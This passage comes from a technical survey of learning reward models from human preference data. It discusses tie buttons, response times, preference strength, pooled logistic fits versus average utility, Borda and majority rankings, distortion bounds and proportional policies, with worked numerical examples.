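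A report of a strong preference also reflects only how the rater felt at that moment. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones in the three-day retest described earlier, but a rater whose mood changes can strongly prefer different answers at different times.

Stated preference strength has so far helped little in practice. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref, where raters marked each preference as clear or slight. Its method compares these marks only within each rater's own answers, so it doesn't matter if one rater says "clear" more readily than another, but the comparison is impossible when each rater gives only one answer. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

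### Permission not to choose

Offering raters a third button for "no preference" or "can't say" separates non-answers that would otherwise be hidden among the votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this identifies the average preference, μ, and the share of non-answers, α, without any assumption about the form of the noise. μ is the share of raters picking A minus the share picking B, and α is the share pressing the third button.

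If raters split 70/30 between A and B when they have to choose, then with the extra button 55% might pick A, 15% might pick B and 30% might pick neither. μ is still 0.4, and α is 0.3. The maximum persistent disagreement τ falls from 0.84 to 0.54, but τ could still be 0, because every rater might give the three responses at random in those proportions.

The button is most informative when it leaves no dissenting votes. In the earlier population, where 40% of raters always pick A and 60% never have an answer, nobody would choose B if the button were available, so a developer who had planned a second model for B's apparent supporters could drop that plan.

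In Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, a rule that used the extra button could recognize questions where the right response was to ask further, but it could not tell questions where the developer should average the answers from those where the developer should personalize. Repeats could separate those two kinds but could not recognize the questions that called for asking further. Only the combination reliably identified all three kinds. Measuring non-answers also takes less data. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the guarantee requires about 1,900 answers per question with the extra button, compared with about 30,000 repeat pairs.

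These results assume that raters press the button exactly when they have no answer. Some will press it to finish sooner, and others will guess because they think they should have an opinion. A single button also doesn't distinguish raters who like both answers equally from those who find both unacceptable, so separate buttons would be more useful.

Suppose choices follow the logistic rule and a rater calls a tie whenever the utility difference, including noise, is smaller than h. The probability of picking A is then L(β·x − h), the same curve as for strong preferences, so in principle ties can identify the distribution of types.

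For example, if h is 1 and two equal camps have utility differences of 2 and −2, 22% of answers are ties. If everyone is indifferent, 46% are. But indifferent raters with a lower threshold, h = 0.45, would also call ties 22% of the time. To distinguish them from the two camps, the developer would need to vary the questions and again assume that raters share a threshold.

### How long the rater takes

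People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favors one option by enough. A large utility difference pushes the evidence steadily in one direction, while with a small one it wanders. In the simplest version, choices follow the logistic rule, and the average time for a utility difference d is proportional to

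(2/d) × tanh(d/2)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The table sets the average time for an indifferent rater to 1.

| Utility difference | Picks the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |

If a vote splits evenly, quick answers suggest that raters have opposing preferences, while slow answers suggest that they are guessing. This inference needs only one answer per rater, but it depends on the assumed model of response times. A rater can also answer quickly because of a passing mood, not a lasting preference.

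Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that response times can reveal a preference even when the shape of the noise is unknown. Their argument assumes that people answer faster when the utility difference at the moment of choice, including noise, is larger. Suppose A is ahead of B among the answers given within five seconds, within ten seconds, and within every other time limit. Then, for any given size, momentary differences at least that large favor A at least as often as B. The average difference must therefore favor A.

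For one person with noisy choices, that average is the person's preference. For a group whose members each answer once, it is the group's average preference, provided that everyone's response speed depends on utility in the same way. The momentary differences still combine lasting tastes with noise, so this result doesn't identify τ.

The main practical obstacle is that raters differ in speed. In the table, a rater with a utility difference of 4 who is half as fast as others takes 0.96 on average, almost as long as an indifferent rater of normal speed. *ResponseRank* deals with this by ranking response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from the same rater. It then trains the reward model to give larger utility differences to the comparisons that took less time.

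In simulations where groups differed in speed, this method matched the ordinary logistic fit with 61% to 83% of the data. A method that converted response times directly into utility differences, without allowing for differences in speed, did worse than ignoring time.

*ResponseRank* also proves that a group containing only one comparison contributes exactly what it would to an ordinary logistic fit. Grouping by rater therefore gains nothing if each rater answers once. The developer would have to compare different people, perhaps after timing each on a question with an obvious answer.

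Real response times were also not a useful signal on MultiPref, even though the method had many answers per rater there. This is possibly because raters also had to mark the strength of their preferences and justify them, which added to the recorded time. The method can work with a better signal, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 points when it used agreement between raters instead.

A developer who assigns questions at random could still use response times to compare questions, because fast and slow raters would be spread evenly across them. A limited budget for repeats would be well spent on questions where raters split evenly and answered unusually quickly for the length of the text.

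### What each kind of answer identifies

None of these single answers identifies τ without an assumption about noise.

| One answer per rater | What it identifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Average weights, and each type's lead over its opposite | Linear utility, logistic noise |
| Choice among three | Whole distribution of weights | Linear utility, logistic noise |
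| Choice among three, no known features | Averages and correlations of utilities, up to shift and scale | Utilities jointly normal |
| Strong preference or not | Whole distribution of weights, for almost every threshold | Linear utility, a shared threshold, and either no noise (with weights of equal length) or logistic noise |
| Choice with a "no answer" button | μ and α, and a lower ceiling on τ | Raters press the button exactly when they have no answer |
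| Choice with a tie button | Whole distribution of weights, for almost every threshold | Linear utility, logistic noise, a shared threshold |
| Choice with response time | Direction of the average preference, if one answer leads at every time limit | Stronger momentary preferences give faster answers, in the same way for everyone |

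## What the distinction changes in the trained model

A developer who trains one model for everybody may have no reason to find out whether raters disagree or choose unreliably. The model has to balance raters' interests somehow, and the natural way is to average their utilities. Ge and colleagues showed that one comparison per rater is enough to find the average weights when utility is linear. The developer would then train the same model for any two populations with the same average weights.

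The theorem is correct, but the argument also relies on two assumptions, neither of which is generally true: that the pooled fit computes this average, and that the average is enough to make every decision the developer faces.

### A minority that cares more

Suppose answers differ only in how much they flatter the user. For 75% of raters the weight on flattery is +1, and for the other 25% it is −5. The average weight is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so less flattery would raise average utility. Under the logistic choice rule, the votes are:

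| Difference in flattery | Raters at +1 who pick more | Raters at −5 who pick more | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 7.6% | 48.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.0% | 66.1% |

When two answers barely differ, the vote agrees with the average. At larger differences, the minority already votes against flattery nearly every time, so a stronger dislike adds almost no votes, while support for flattery among the other raters keeps rising. The vote switches to favoring flattery at a difference of about 0.63.

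The pooled fit therefore depends on which answers the developer compares. Pairs that differ by 0.1 in flattery give a weight of −0.48, close to the true average, while pairs that differ by 1 give +0.20. An equal mix gives +0.19 because large differences dominate the likelihood. A developer who trained on that mix would make the model more flattering, and each extra unit of flattery would lower average utility by 0.5. Using only the small differences would avoid this mistake, but the more flattering answer would then get 48.8% of votes, and it takes about 7,000 votes to bring the margin of error down to the 1.2-point gap from 50%.

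*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled fit instead produces weights proportional to a weighted average of raters' weights, where each rater's influence is the average variance of that rater's choices. Raters with more predictable choices therefore count for less. If differences in flattery have a standard deviation of 1, a rater at −5 has only 36% of the influence of a rater at +1. The result is proportional to 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.36 × 5, or about +0.3. The possible harm has no limit. If the minority's weight were −100, 55% of raters would still choose the more flattering response at a difference of 1, even though the average weight would be about −24.

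Even the estimate of the average depends on raters being equally noisy. If the minority cares only as much as everyone else but answers five times as consistently, the votes are the same, but the true average is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, so the model should flatter more.

The pooled fit does rank answers by average utility in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, except for some unusual distributions, when raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer. This assumption could describe careless errors, but it describes taste poorly because someone who dislikes flattery dislikes it in every answer.

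Aouad and colleagues assume only that tastes are symmetric, so that each rater above the average is matched by one below it. The majority on each pair then prefers the answer with the higher average utility, although the pooled fit can still go wrong. Their sign estimator instead fits the utility function that agrees with the most individual votes. In a simulation with artificial raters modeled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help with the flattery example at a difference of 1, where tastes are lopsided and the majority prefers the answer with the lower average utility.

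### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks answers by Borda count when each answer has its own utility and no features connect them. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers, if every pair appears equally often. The ranking follows because the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher utility has more predicted wins, so it also had more real ones.

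Suppose 60% of raters always rank three answers ABC and 40% always rank them BCA. Each row shows how often one answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled fit puts B first, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it comes first only because the comparisons include C, which it beats. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40, and A also comes first if the developer includes C less than half as often as each of the other two. Average utility, unlike this ranking, doesn't depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

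In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated respondents' utilities for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions, then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. Most rankings were stable, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

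### What it takes to learn the average

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. They make different assumptions from Ge and colleagues, whose result seems to contradict theirs. In one of their proofs, they multiply everyone's utilities by some number, divide those raters' share of the population by the same number, and fill the rest of the population with indifferent raters who choose at random. As the number grows, the average utilities stay the same but the vote approaches 50%. If one rater in a thousand has a utility difference of 1,000 between two options and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is 1 and the option with the higher average gets 50.05% of the vote. With one rater in a million and a difference of a million, the average is still 1, but that option gets 50.00005%. No sample size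 chosen in advance is enough for all such populations.

Ge and colleagues exclude these cases by giving every rater weights of the same length. They also use linear utility to connect different questions. Without that connection, a 55% vote on one pair of answers could come from the flattery population, whose average utility difference is −0.5, or from identical raters with a difference of +0.2.

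Anonymous comparisons can't supply the variance of utility differences between raters either. Shirali and colleagues prove this for all methods that minimize a sum of losses over single comparisons, which includes most practical training methods. The variance matters because it explains much of the gap between the average and the vote. If d̄ is the average utility difference and L the logistic function, the share voting for an answer is approximately

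L(d̄) + ½ L″(d̄) × variance of d

In the flattery example at a difference of 1, the first term is 37.8%. The variance is 6.75, so the second term adds 19.4 points. The total of 57.2% is close to the actual 55.0%.

Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance from pairs of comparisons labeled by the same person, training a model to predict both answers together. They then add the second term to direct preference optimization. In a small simulation, this moved the trained model toward the options with the highest average utility. However, the variance estimate is an approximation, and it is too low when preferences are strong. In the flattery example, it would be 1.8 even with unlimited data and the correct average. This may be why a correction stronger than the theoretical one worked better in their simulation.

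A method can recover the average exactly if it has answers from every type of rater on every question. Shirali and colleagues do this by training only on the questions where all the types agree. In the flattery example, a panel that mirrors the population has three raters at +1 and one at −5. When the two answers differ by 1 in flattery, all four raters pick the more flattering answer 0.26% of the time and the less flattering one 1.93% of the time. Among unanimous panels, the odds are therefore 7.4 to 1 against the more flattering answer, and the log odds of choosing it are −2, exactly four times the average of −0.5. Unanimous panels give the right answer here because the rater who hates flattery so rarely picks the more flattering answer.

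The method loses the data from the 98% of panels that disagree, because it discards their answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three rater types, any loss that trains the model directly and recovers the best policy must discard these answers. A developer who knows each rater's type can avoid this by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

A test of the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B used three artificial rater types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For models trained with direct preference optimization, unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison favors the unanimity method, because the researchers repeatedly drew answers from all three types until they agreed, which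 takes far more answers per label. The 89.6% also supports developers who doubt that the distinction matters, since pooling the types' answers didn't do badly here despite strong built-in disagreement.

### How bad it can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the worst case. They put every rater's utilities between 0 and 1 and let a rater pick A over B with probability L(b(u_A − u_B)), where a larger b means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. With one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

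(b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ) / (1 − e⁻ᵇ)

This is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and 5.00 for b = 10.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. For b = 5, suppose 2.47% of raters give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.01. The votes on every pair then split evenly. A's average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but the votes don't distinguish A from the others. A method can only pick at random, and with many answers it will nearly always miss A.

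Gölz and colleagues show that the pooled fit can do worse than this minimum. When b is large, its distortion is at least about b, twice the minimum. The upper bound they prove is the square of the minimum, or 25 for b = 10. These figures ignore the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the pooled fit's distortion can grow exponentially with b.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum with or without the penalty. It trains a model to produce a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would, on average, beat in head-to-head votes.

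Collecting more comparisons from each rater would help only if the developer is willing to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues consider methods that give an answer no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses every majority vote. They prove that the same minimum applies to all such methods, however many comparisons each rater makes. In their example, the answer with the highest average utility can lose every majority vote.

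### Finding the majority's choice

Another defense of pooled training replaces the average as the target with the majority winner, the answer that beats every other in a majority vote. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that if such an answer exists and each pair of answers has exactly one label, the pooled fit ranks it first. They argue that having one label per pair is common because a second would double the cost, and that this helps explain why the standard method works so well.

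But the majority in this theorem is the majority among the collected labels, and with one label per pair, that is one person. If 60% of the population rank ABC, 40% rank BCA, and a different random rater judges each pair, then A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and the fit gives a three-way tie. So the fit finds the winner of the labels, as the theorem guarantees, but that winner is more often B than A, the population's majority choice.

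A working reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once instead of fitting each one separately, so in effect it averages labels from many raters. To the extent that it does, the vote shares matter again, and so does the Borda count.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), and with enough raters it puts A first in the example. Huang and colleagues criticized this step because it trains on a 3-to-2 vote as if it were 5 to 0. The majority label removes errors if all five raters share a preference and two slipped, but it does harm if those two want something else, because it removes their preferences.

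The majority's choice is also not the answer with the highest average utility. At a difference of 1 in the flattery example, this method would learn to flatter, which some developers may want. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer who follows the average does that. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only gives the majority's answer ignores everyone else. They would like a model to reflect the preferences of different groups, and they show that standard training doesn't satisfy their version of that requirement.

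### Decisions that depend on the source

Suppose the vote for a more flattering answer is 55%, and compare two populations that would produce it. In one, every rater has a utility difference of +0.2. The other is the flattery population at a difference of 1. The table shows the average utility of four policies, with the less flattering answer set to 0:

| Policy | Everyone at +0.2 | 75% at +1, 25% at −5 |
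|---|---|---|
| More flattery for everyone | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Less flattery for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever answer each rater picked once | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Whichever answer each rater truly prefers | +0.20 | +0.75 |

Personalizing from a single vote is a large improvement in the second population, but in the first, where everyone agrees, it gives 45% of people the worse answer because of a slip. Cleaning the data by discarding the 45% of votes for less flattery does no harm in the first population, but in the second it excludes the raters with the most to lose.

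Neither approach suits a third population, in which 10% of raters always pick the more flattering answer and 90% can't say which answer is better but must pick one. The vote is again 55%, but here the developer should ask raters a better question or have the model ask users what they want.

Saravanan and colleagues built the simulation described earlier around these three responses. The right response to a question was to ask further if α was above 0.15, to personalize if only τ was above 0.15, and to average out the noise if neither was. The true values of τ and α were 0.02 and 0.02 for questions that called for averaging, 0.35 and 0.02 for personalizing, and 0.02 and 0.35 for asking further. Single answers alone led to the right response about one time in three, roughly the rate expected by chance.

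This demonstrates the theorem more than it tests it on realistic data, because the researchers deliberately gave all three kinds of question the same vote splits. In practice, the split alone is sometimes enough to decide. By the limits on τ and α given earlier, a majority above about 96% keeps both below 0.15, so averaging is the right choice under this rule. On closer votes, a developer could use past experience with similar questions, but only if they already have it, for example from earlier repeats.

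Limiting inequality also requires more than the average. Ge and colleagues consider a score that subtracts a penalty for unequal utilities:

score = average utility − a × standard deviation of utility

The developer chooses a according to how much inequality matters. Suppose a joke in an answer has a utility of +1 for half of raters and −1 for the other half, while a plain answer has a utility of 0 for everyone. The vote is even, as it would be if nobody cared about the joke. With a = 0.5, the joke's score is −0.5 in the divided population and 0 in the indifferent one.

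Ge and colleagues also study the case where a developer offers several answers and each person uses the one they like best. If the developer offers both the joke and the plain answer, half of the divided raters gain 1, for an average gain of 0.5 among divided raters, while the indifferent raters gain nothing. As before, distinguishing these cases takes either two comparisons or one graded comparison per rater.

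A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs still more information, because this requires comparing levels of utility between groups, and choices reveal only differences in utility between options. Adding 10 to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices but can change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' utilities avoid this problem. Ge and colleagues avoid it by assuming that every rater's utility has the same zero point and that all raters' weight vectors have the same length.

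### Working with every compatible population

A developer can look for a policy that does reasonably well in every population that could have produced the votes, instead of guessing which one did. Nash learning does this for average utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does it for proportional representation, meaning that if 30% of raters like an answer best, the model should give that answer about 30% of the time.

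Exact proportionality is impossible with pairwise votes alone, because populations with different favorites can produce the same votes. The two populations described earlier both split evenly on every question. In the first, half rank the options ABC and half CBA, so B is nobody's favorite. In the second, half rank them BAC and half CAB, so A is nobody's favorite. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the set of all shares that could have produced the votes, and choose a policy close to that set.

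People whose favorite is A pick it against every rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest vote share in any pairing. The same limit applies to B and C. If 60% of people rank the options ABC and 40% rank them BCA, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares, and the votes are enough to determine them. A proportional model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the pooled fit would favor B and majority rule would choose A.

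When every pair splits evenly, each of the three answers has a limit of 50%, and the limits total 150%. A simple policy gives each answer a probability in proportion to its limit, here one third each. If half the raters favor A, their favorite appears one third of the time, which is two thirds of their fair share, and no group can get a smaller fraction of its fair share. Kim and colleagues require a guarantee of this kind. They also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and they add a setting that moves the policy gradually toward the majority winner.

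The set of compatible populations is still narrower than it could be, because the method assumes that every rater follows a fixed ranking and so treats all choice noise as preference. In the earlier example, raters share utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C and choose by the logistic rule. The limits are 67%, 33% and 20%, so the simple policy gives A 56% of the time, B 28% and C 17%. Every rater would be better off if the policy always gave A, which would raise average utility from 0.96 to 1.39. But a population made up of six groups, each with its own fixed ranking, could produce exactly the same votes. In that population, 57% of raters like A best, 29% like B best and 14% like C best, so the same policy is almost perfectly proportional to their first choices.
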